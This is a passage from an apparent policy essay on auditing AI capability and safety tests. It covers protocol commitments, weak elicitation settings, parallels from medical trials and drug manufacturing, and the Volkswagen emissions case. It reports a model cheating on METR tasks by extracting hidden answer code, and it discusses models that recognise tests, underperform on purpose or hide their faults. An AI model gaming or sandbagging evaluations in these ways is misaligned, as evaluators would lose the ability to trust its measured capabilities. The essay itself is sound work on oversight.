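*Overlapping commitments.* Developer A could lodge ten protocols for the same model, each with slightly different prompts, then report one result and abandon the other nine as "superseded". This would bring its chance of a clean result back to about 89%. Consecutive numbers and the duty to reveal abandoned plans would make the nine near-copies easy for the auditor to spot. The records of which weights each system loaded would also show whether the abandoned tests had started. The rule should allow only one open protocol for each test of a model. If the developer abandons a test after it has started, the model should count as having failed unless the developer can show that something broke.

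A vague plan leaves less obvious traces. "Train on suitable data until performance is satisfactory" would fit almost any run, as would a budget of "1 to 50 million chip-hours". The auditor can give the plan to two people who don't know the outcome and ask them to pick the matching run from several in the log. If they can't, the plan was too vague to count as a commitment. The outside party sees only a hash, so it can't tell whether a plan is vague when the developer lodges it. The auditor should therefore open a few plans at random soon afterwards, while there is still time to demand better ones.

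A developer that routinely amends its plans can make each one fit whatever happened. But honest researchers also make many amendments. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) records 147 amendments to its own evaluation. Its researchers verified each one, disclosed at the point of use any that affected a hypothesis, and kept every negative result.

The timing and direction of amendments are therefore more informative than their number. A change made before any results exist is usually harmless. Suppose Developer A changed its scoring rules 12 times after seeing results, and every change made the model look safer. If honest changes were equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance 1 time in 4,096. Real changes are less balanced, because engineers look hardest for faults when a result surprises them, so the pattern justifies reading the amendments closely but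 does not prove dishonesty. For any change made after the first result, the developer should report the outcome under both the old and the new rules.

The most serious weakness of a commitment is that it proves only that a plan existed by a certain date. A developer could run the test privately, find settings under which the model passes, and then file those settings as its protocol. Every hash and date would be valid. Thomas and colleagues explain that preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet, whereas anyone with access to a language model can try an analysis on it immediately.

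The researchers propose registering an experiment before running it on the next eligible model to be released. To test this, they tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, when humans had presumably written them all. In the other, the models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, the researchers checked whether it also did so on the next. It did not in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. The researchers also followed their own proposal, registering the experiment after trying 14 of the models and before the other six were released. On the first of those six, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding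 on its predecessor no longer did so.

Developer A could do the equivalent by lodging the test protocol before the training run starts, as in the example above. I would expect this to block fewer tricks than it did in the experiment, because a company's next model may closely resemble the one on which it rehearsed. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, at least half of the false findings still failed to carry over, but that leaves many that could. Keeping the tasks secret protects better against rehearsal.

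The auditor can also compare the date of each protocol with the records of loaded weights. If the test software loaded the model on day 47 and Developer A lodged the protocol on day 49, Developer A had a chance to see the result first. If a trial ran on machines outside those records, the only evidence of it would probably be the memories of the people who ran it.

### The objection that nobody can plan research

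Committing to test protocols before a run doesn't stop staff from adding tests later. Researchers will say that they can't know in advance what they will need to test, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example. While a small number of staff were using a model trained for long tasks, they saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A rule that allowed only planned tests would have done harm there. With commitments, staff would lodge a new protocol under a new number, and the log would show that they had added it after seeing the failures.

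The objection is stronger for everyday experiments, which use most of a developer's research computing and often depend on yesterday's results. If the rule required a full plan for each one, engineers would soon be copying the same vague paragraph into every form. The drafter can avoid this by asking for less detail when a job is small:

| Size of job | Before it starts | Most that could fit into 120 million chip-hours |
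|---|---|---|
| 216,000 chip-hours or more | A full plan with its own number | 555 |
| 2,160 to 216,000 | One line in a weekly list, which the developer commits as a single hash | 55,555 |
| Under 2,160 (one accelerator for the quarter) | No commitment; ordinary log entries only | No fixed limit |

Each line in the weekly list would give a job's purpose, starting checkpoint, data and budget. Jobs that continue training the same model would count together, as they would for the minimum size for shared projects.

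Safety tests need a different rule because they use so little computing power. Any test a developer will cite to support an approval should have a full protocol, whatever its size. Staff can still run exploratory tests freely, as long as they log them.

For the largest runs, the developer will have done most of the planning anyway. Belfield argues that companies already hold the information on his list and could document it for a small fraction of the run's cost. OpenAI's recent practice supports this. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development or deployment.

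Outside assessors can also set their questions early. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that before a planned four months of examining models inside OpenAI, Apollo Research set out four claims to assess in two stages. One was that training had not given the models an incentive to subvert oversight. Apollo could state that claim without knowing what it would find or every test it would need.

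A little reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable, so the tiers shouldn't depend only on computing budget. In its August announcement, OpenAI applied some of its monitoring rules only to models above a capability threshold. A drafter could similarly require a full plan for any further training of a developer's most capable model, even if the training would take only a few thousand chip-hours.

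## What advance registration has done to selective reporting

Medical researchers have filed their plans in advance for more than 20 years, so there is some evidence on whether this changes what they report. They enter each plan in a public registry that dates it, rather than lodging a hash. The plan names a primary outcome, the one result that will be used to judge whether the treatment worked. Without a primary outcome named in advance, a team could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever came out well. Even if the treatment did nothing, a team testing twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 64% chance of at least one apparent success.

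### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance. All the later ones were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, before their results were published.

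| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. The best evidence that registration contributed is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on something other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present those results as the primary outcome, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, much as in the earlier ones.

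But not all of the later trials were registered before they began. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, and 12 of the 25 had received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Those investigators may still have registered their trials before seeing any results, which matters most, but the study doesn't show that they did.

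Other changes around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. They found it more plausible that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help. They also noted that the agency was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and they acknowledged that their study design couldn't show what caused the fall.

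Later trials also measured different outcomes. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 10 of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are usually easier to change than death rates. But among trials that counted deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events, the number showing a benefit also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes can't explain most of the overall fall.

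Very large trials often fail to show a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The NHLBI's 8% is lower still, so it probably reflects the particular treatments as well as the reporting rules.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

Some psychology journals go further than registration by offering registered reports, where the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Researchers then have much less reason to hunt for a positive finding, because the journal will publish a negative one too.

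*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is too high to be a full record of what psychologists found. The share of positive results should be

(share of hypotheses that are true × power) + (share that are false × 5%),

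where power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power. At that level, the share of positive results could not exceed 80% even if every hypothesis were true.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the format itself accounts for. Researchers chose to use the format, perhaps for risky ideas or for replications of findings they doubted. At 80% power, a 44% success rate would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true. If psychologists sent their safer ideas to ordinary journals, the success rate there would be higher than 44% even with unbiased reporting. Scheel and colleagues conclude only that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap.

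### When nobody compares the plan with the paper

Registration alone doesn't make researchers follow their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each with its registry entry or protocol. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a standard under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare any change.

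The plans listed 915 outcomes, and the papers left out 386 of them. Researchers also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives slightly different counts for the same project, with 354 outcomes left out and 357 added. Researchers took more care with primary outcomes, but the papers for 13 of the 67 trials still left out at least one.

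In total, 58 trials (87%) had a discrepancy. Some discrepancies may have been innocent, since a typical plan listed about a dozen secondary outcomes and an author might drop some to save space. But Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct, so authors could have avoided most of these discrepancies by adding a sentence to declare the change. Authors declared only 14% of the outcomes they added.

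Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier comparisons. In the median comparison, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Eight of the comparisons also covered the direction of the discrepancies, which favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
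|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, as online comments |

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Editors at *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. The journals had promised to uphold the standard, but they faced almost no consequences for ignoring a breach.

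### Unofficial tests in drug factories

Drug makers resemble AI developers more closely than academics do, because they test their own products and lose money when a test fails. Their factories test each batch against limits set in advance. One common method is chromatography. An analyst injects a dissolved sample into an instrument, which produces a chart, called a chromatogram, of the ingredients and impurities.

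An analyst who fears a bad result can inject the sample first as a "trial", look at the chart, and then decide what to do about the official test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls repeated testing in search of a pass "testing into compliance". Its guidance on manufacturing records, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), prohibits the practice. *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency later added that trial injections of this kind are never appropriate.

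Inspectors have used files left on instruments to catch companies omitting trial tests from their official records. BioSpace's *FDA Slams Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd For Continued Violations At Plant* reproduces a warning letter to Sun, a large Indian drug maker. Several trial injections of one batch had exceeded the limit for unknown impurities. Inspectors found 5,301 deleted chromatograms, many from trial injections, on a computer that ran two of the laboratory's instruments. A senior quality control officer confirmed that staff had often run such trials.

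A more recent warning letter, to AVA Inc., says inspectors found charts from vial location 61 on an instrument, which an analyst said the laboratory used for trial injections (FDA, 2026). The analyst had tested one sample twice and reported the more favourable result, although both were within the limit. An auditor of AI tests should take an unreported pass as seriously as an unreported failure, since it shows that someone was choosing among results.

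Companies may try to destroy this evidence. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, employees at a Fresenius Kabi Oncology plant in India removed computers and deleted spreadsheets before an inspection in January 2013. Inspectors still found that staff had run "demo" injections before the official ones, and the company eventually paid $50 million to settle a criminal case. Such cases include only companies that inspectors caught, so they don't show how many others destroyed evidence successfully.

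The FDA's guidance contains several controls that would work for AI tests. Laboratories should save data after every injection, including aborted ones, and keep invalidated results with the reasons for rejecting them. The people responsible for a record's content should not have administrator rights over the system that stores it. Developer A's test software should therefore make a log entry as soon as it loads a model and save each task's result as it finishes. Testers should not be able to delete the log entries or the results. If they stopped nine tests and reported the tenth, there would still be records of the nine.

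### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

Developers have already chosen which private results to publish on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

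Using data collected between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Including the leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The abstract of the later conference version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

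Keeping the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because the scores differ partly by luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operators pointed out that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped. That is true, but a developer who keeps the higher score benefits from exactly this kind of noise. For N identical models, the expected gain is

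gain ≈ c × standard error of one score,

where c is about 0.56 for two tries, 1.5 for ten and 2 for 27. The margins in the experiment were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals. Luck alone would then add about 20 points to the best of 27.

LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new users vote. The two estimates are compatible, since more votes mean less noise. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena also objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

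The operators denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could test variants privately, and that their policy had been public since March 2024. They also defended private testing as a way for developers to find their best model. This is reasonable, because if the 27 variants really differ, picking the highest score tends to find a better model, even though it also partly rewards luck.

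Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once. Arena has changed its rules less than that. Its policy as of April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena labels the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But once a test of a public model begins, Arena will not stop it and will publish the score.

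### Making comparison and missing results count

Registration has clearly helped outsiders find selective reporting, but the evidence that it prevents selective reporting is weaker. For AI safety tests, the rule should therefore require an auditor to compare every plan with the log by a fixed date. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours to check each trial. If Developer A closed 60 test protocols in a quarter, the same work would take 60 to 420 hours, or less than 11 weeks for one person even at the slowest pace.

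The developer also has to face a consequence when a result is missing. Counting an unexplained abandoned test as a failure would create one, provided that a failure can delay a release. If the auditor can only write a letter, Developer A may respond much as the medical journals did.

Secrecy makes the auditor's role more important than it is in medicine. Goldacre and colleagues could check the trials because registry entries were public. Outsiders can't read a plan from its hash, so only the auditor can compare the plans with the results. The rule should at least require the auditor to publish how many protocols the developer opened, completed, abandoned and changed after seeing results. The developer could publish the protocols themselves after a delay, with any dangerous details removed.

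The rule should still let developers try many versions of a model and choose the safest. Suppose Developer A tests 27 unsafe versions, each with a 20% chance of passing by luck. About five would pass, and Developer A might honestly believe it had found a safe one. It should log all 27 results, then test its chosen version three more times on new tasks under a new protocol, so that one lucky pass isn't enough.

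## Checking whether a recorded capability test was a full one

A developer can log every test result accurately and still make a dangerous model look safe by giving it little chance to succeed. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much better the model would have done with more attempts, better tools or fewer refusals.

Suppose Developer A files a protocol for testing its model on 200 hacking tasks. The model passes if it solves fewer than 40, and it gets 10 attempts per task instead of the 100 in the earlier example. It has a 5% chance of succeeding at each attempt on 60 of the tasks and can't solve the other 140. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving any given one of the 60 within n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n.

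| Attempts per task | Chance of solving each of the 60 | Tasks solved, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 | Pass |
| 10 | 40% | 24 | Pass |
| 50 | 92% | 55 | Fail |
| 100 | 99% | 60 | Fail |

The model is the same in every row, and all four log entries would be true.

Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model often repeats its mistakes. If the model scored 5% by always solving three of 60 tasks and never solving the other 57, more attempts would not raise its score. The fair number of attempts also depends on the attacker. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attempt worked and try again, whereas someone growing a pathogen might wait weeks to find out.

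### Settings that move a score

| Setting | A weak choice | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Vague instructions, or an answer format that the model often gets wrong | A hash of the prompt file, which the developer keeps for the auditor |
| Tools and harness | No way to run code, or a harness that deletes the model's earlier reasoning | The tools, their versions and how the harness handles long histories |
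| Time and tokens | A limit that stops long tasks before the end | The limits, and how many attempts reached them |
| Attempts | One try at a task that an attacker could repeat | The result of every attempt |
| Scoring rule | Crashed attempts count as failures | The rule, and the score under any reasonable alternative |
| Refusals | Safety training stays in place, and a refusal counts as inability | The version of the model, and the number of refusals |
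| Further training | None, although an attacker could train a stolen copy | The method, the data and the chip-hours |

Weak settings compound each other. If Developer A's model also refused 80% of requests at random, its chance of solving a task on each attempt would fall from 5% to 1%, and its chance of solving it within 50 attempts would fall from 92% to 39%. To keep refusals from lowering scores, some developers test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

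Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their test settings. Anthropic gave results over five attempts for some virology tasks, OpenAI gave them over 12 for some hacking tasks, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt, it would solve 23% of the tasks in five attempts, 46% in 12 and 92% in 50, so readers need the number of attempts to compare scores from different companies. The comparison lists no elicitation methods for the other five developers, though they may have used some without publishing them.

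Google DeepMind reported giving its model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours on tests of machine-learning research. Both come to about 32 hours, so a log that gave only the total time would not show which option the testers chose.

### Two examples from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

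| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness is sensible for ranking models because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. But a safety test with those settings would badly underestimate what Astra can do at these games. An auditor could not have spotted the problem from the cost either, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

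The choice of harness can also distort comparisons between models. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. An auditor who compares this year's test with last year's should check that the harness hasn't changed.

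The scoring rule can matter just as much. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
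|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. But it might have been able to solve the task honestly, and breaking into a test is a hacking skill. The log should therefore give the number of cheating attempts and the score under all three rules. It should also keep the exact text of prompts and task instructions, partly because METR believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

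### The desk review

An auditor can find many weak tests by reading records, without access to the model. The work is quickest in this order.

The auditor begins by checking that the entry records every setting in the first settings table above. Some won't, because even published reports on new models can be vague. OpenAI said in its GPT-5 report that it used extra training, prompting and other methods "where relevant", but according to the Future of Life Institute it didn't specify which tests received which. The rule should require the test software to record the settings automatically, and it should let the auditor assume the weakest plausible value for any missing setting. An entry that omits the number of attempts would then count as one attempt.

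Next, the auditor compares the settings with the committed protocol. Any difference needs a dated amendment. The comparison would not catch Developer A's ten attempts, because the protocol allowed only ten.

That weakness should show up when the auditor compares the test with the developer's products and advertised scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how large the difference can be. The company turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised long histories instead of deleting the oldest parts. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth. OpenAI later put Astra's 99.9% score on Astra's launch page.

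If a developer gives customers a harness that remembers earlier steps, its hacking test should use one too. A developer that advertises a coding score from 50 attempts should explain why its safety test used ten. Matching the product's settings is only the minimum, because attackers can add their own tools. The developer should turn off the product's refusals and filters during a capability test and test those safeguards separately.

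The auditor then reads transcripts of the attempts. A program can search all of them for refusals, error messages and attempts that stopped at the token limit, and a person can read a random sample for failures the program missed. If 5% of attempts contained such a failure, reading 60 at random would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor should ask for the model's full reasoning where it exists, because a summary could leave out the moment when a tool stopped working.

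Transcripts are less reliable when the model recognises the test and does worse on purpose. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning and saw that it was often about how the evaluation worked. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, but warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them.

Finally, the auditor asks how the score grew with effort. When effort is measured in attempts, the developer can work this out from existing results by counting how many tasks the model would have solved with fewer attempts. Developer A's model would have solved about 14 tasks in five attempts and 24 in ten. A score still rising at the last budget tried is a lower bound, so the auditor can conclude from the log that the model can solve at least 24 tasks, but not that it would solve fewer than 40 with more effort.

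A drafter could allow a test to support an approval only if doubling the number of attempts adds no more than five solved tasks. In this example, doubling from ten to 20 adds about 14, and doubling from 50 to 100 adds about four. Developers could run the same check on time and tokens, but this usually requires new runs with higher limits. If a score never levels off, the developer should test up to the budget of a realistic attacker and state that budget.

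Even when a model's score levels off as its reasoning budget rises, a different harness can raise it much further. The lines on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which each plot one model's score at rising levels of reasoning, typically level off. In the Standard harness, Astra gained 21 points between low and medium effort but only about three at the last step. A different harness took its score to almost 100%, though an auditor might reasonably have guessed from the Standard results that it would settle near 70%. The auditor should therefore ask what happened when the developer changed the prompt and harness as well as the reasoning budget.

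*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a similar desk check called a methodology review. Reviewers would also ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. The forum cautions that such a review can't catch faults that appear only when the test runs. Some of those faults show up in transcripts, but finding others requires rerunning the test.

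### What developers have admitted and promised

In October 2024, Anthropic published its first review of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the most serious risks from its models. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that the company had finished one set of evaluations three days late. In some other evaluations, standard techniques such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers might have produced "slightly better model performance". Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk because the models were still well below its danger thresholds.

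That may be right, but the announcement gave no scores with and without the missing techniques, so outsiders had to trust the company's use of "slightly". An auditor could have checked it against a record of how the score grew with effort.

Anthropic's original policy required at least 1% of computing to go to elicitation. If that meant 1% of the final training run, Developer A would need to use 115,000 chip-hours, enough for about 14 full tests of the size described earlier. The October 2024 revision replaced the figure with a general duty to match the effort expected from attackers, because specific methods could go out of date. It also ended a requirement to test every three months, which had led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. A drafter who sets tight deadlines could easily cause the same problem.

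Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required tests on models without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might steal the weights or get around the refusals. It also required at least basic further training to help the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no such requirements. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evaluations in regular reports. Anthropic may well test as thoroughly as before, but an auditor now has fewer specific requirements to check a log against.

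Other companies make similar general promises. METR lists an intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities as a common element of developers' safety policies.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers. The methods must also match what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is optional because companies may show compliance with the law in other ways. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

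"State of the art" doesn't specify a number that an auditor can check, but other companies' published practices can help define it. Once major developers report using helpful-only models and dozens of attempts, a developer will find it hard to defend a test that used a single attempt by a model that keeps refusing.

### Haste, ignorance and intent

A weak test has the same effect whatever its cause, so the rule should require a new test in every case. The cause still matters for deciding on a penalty and how much to trust the developer's other entries.

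Capability tests are often rushed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to examine Astra in five business days but received only four and had to narrow its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. An employee of another testing organisation told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

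OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 shows how easily capable people can overlook a bad setting. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI's staff, who found the cause after reading the model's attempts. They said generic harnesses had surprised them in this way before. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate that score, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is good news for the developer, so its staff have much less reason to look for a fault.

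| Explanation | Records that support it | Records that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | The model reached testers days before release, and they cut the attempts on every test | Testers had weeks, or their machines stood idle |
| Ignorance | Product and safety teams used the same weak settings, and fixed them once someone noticed | The same engineers used stronger settings for advertised scores |
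| Intent | Staff weakened the settings after a trial run produced a high score | The settings are older than the model |

Suppose the history of Developer A's test code shows that staff cut the number of attempts in the hacking test from 100 to ten on day 46. If they had received the model that morning, had to release it on day 50, and had shortened every other test too, they were probably just short of time. If the model had solved 52 hacking tasks in a trial on day 45 and staff had shortened only the hacking test, the auditor should ask for the messages staff exchanged between the trial and the change. The rule should require developers to keep the code history, trial results and messages about test settings for as long as the log itself.

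A developer that suspects a stronger method would raise the score can also choose never to try it. Then there will be no high trial score to find, and the settings may look as though nobody had thought about them.

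## Repeating logged tests independently

If a developer never tried a stronger test, somebody else has to run one. A logging rule can give the job to an outside tester, who tests the same weights in two ways:

1. In the exact repeat, the tester obtains the logged checkpoint, confirms its hash and runs the test as the log describes it, with the same tasks, prompts, tools, attempts and scoring. This checks whether the recorded score is true.
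2. In the stronger test, the tester improves the elicitation, for example with more attempts, better tools or some further training. This checks whether the recorded score was a good guide to what the model can do.

An exact repeat can expose an invented score, a scoring error or a switched checkpoint, but not a weak test, because a model given too few attempts will do about as badly the second time.

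Both tests need the logged weights. Companies keep changing the models behind their public services, so sending the old questions to the developer's service may test a different model from the one logged. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

### Volkswagen's passing laboratory results

Car makers have to pass an official laboratory test before they can sell a model in the United States. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, took three diesel cars that had passed and drove them on Californian roads with measuring equipment on board. The researchers worked at West Virginia University, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the study. They compared each car's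 nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of exhaust gases, with the legal limit:

| Car | On five road routes | In the laboratory, on the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | A little over a third of the limit |
| A third car | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly roads | Not tested |

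The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so the engine temperature can't explain the gap.

The laboratory results in the table come from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which repeated the official test exactly in its own laboratory and confirmed that both Volkswagens passed. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that they passed because software in the cars detected the official test and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that the software checked, for example, how often the steering wheel moved, since nobody steers a car on laboratory rollers.

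Volkswagen's software fooled the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for seven years, according to Daly and Krisher (2015) of the Associated Press. Repeating the official test would not have exposed it. The university's researchers found the problem because they chose conditions that Volkswagen had not prepared for. Testers of AI models should likewise use new tasks and a harness that the developer hasn't seen. The tasks should also resemble ordinary work, given research on models that hide their abilities when they recognise a test.

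The EPA changed its testing methods within days of exposing the software. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned manufacturers to expect extra tests under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use. Another EPA official told Congress, "We're going to be unpredictable" (The Washington Times, 2015).

### How large a gap is ordinary

Suppose Developer A logs a test of 100 hacking tasks, which the model passes if it solves fewer than 20. (This and the later examples are invented.) The logged score is 12, but the model solves 31 in an outsider's stronger test. The auditor first asks how likely a gap of 19 would be if the two tests measured the same ability.

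Together, the tests solved 43 tasks out of 200, or 21.5%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such scores, is

√(2 × 0.215 × 0.785 / 100) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 points.

The gap is 19 / 5.8 ≈ 3.3 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance about 1 time in 1,000, so the stronger test very probably brought out more of the model's ability.

By the same formula, any second score from 5 to 22 lies within two standard errors of 12, so an auditor should treat it as ordinary variation. Even if every test was logged honestly, about one comparison in 20 will fall outside that range. A score of 24 in an exact repeat is therefore a reason to rerun the test, and a score of 31 is a reason to ask for an explanation.

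This calculation treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples from one large pool. If the tester uses the same 100 tasks both times, it is better to compare the results task by task, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) does. Say that the model solved ten tasks in both tests, two only in the logged test and 21 only in the stronger one. The tasks that came out the same way both times don't help to separate the tests, so the auditor uses the other 23:

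(21 − 2) / √(21 + 2) ≈ 4.0 standard errors.

The same paper warns against counting repeated runs of one task as independent results. Running 100 tasks ten times doesn't give 1,000 independent results, because the model will probably fail a task that is too hard for it every time. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this mistake on a set of programming problems. It made the margin of error about twice as wide as it should have been for those same problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Repetition could narrow the correct margin for new problems by at most 23%. An auditor who wants to know whether a score would hold on other tasks therefore needs more tasks. Extra runs are more useful for checking a recorded score on the recorded tasks, and Zhou found that two or three were enough to measure how much a score varies between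 runs.

That variation differs greatly between tests. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) had ten model set-ups repeat 28 physics-software tasks five times each, and the standard deviation of their scores averaged 1.3 points out of 100. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, found that almost 90% of its results varied by less than one point, but the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points on one test with 100 questions.

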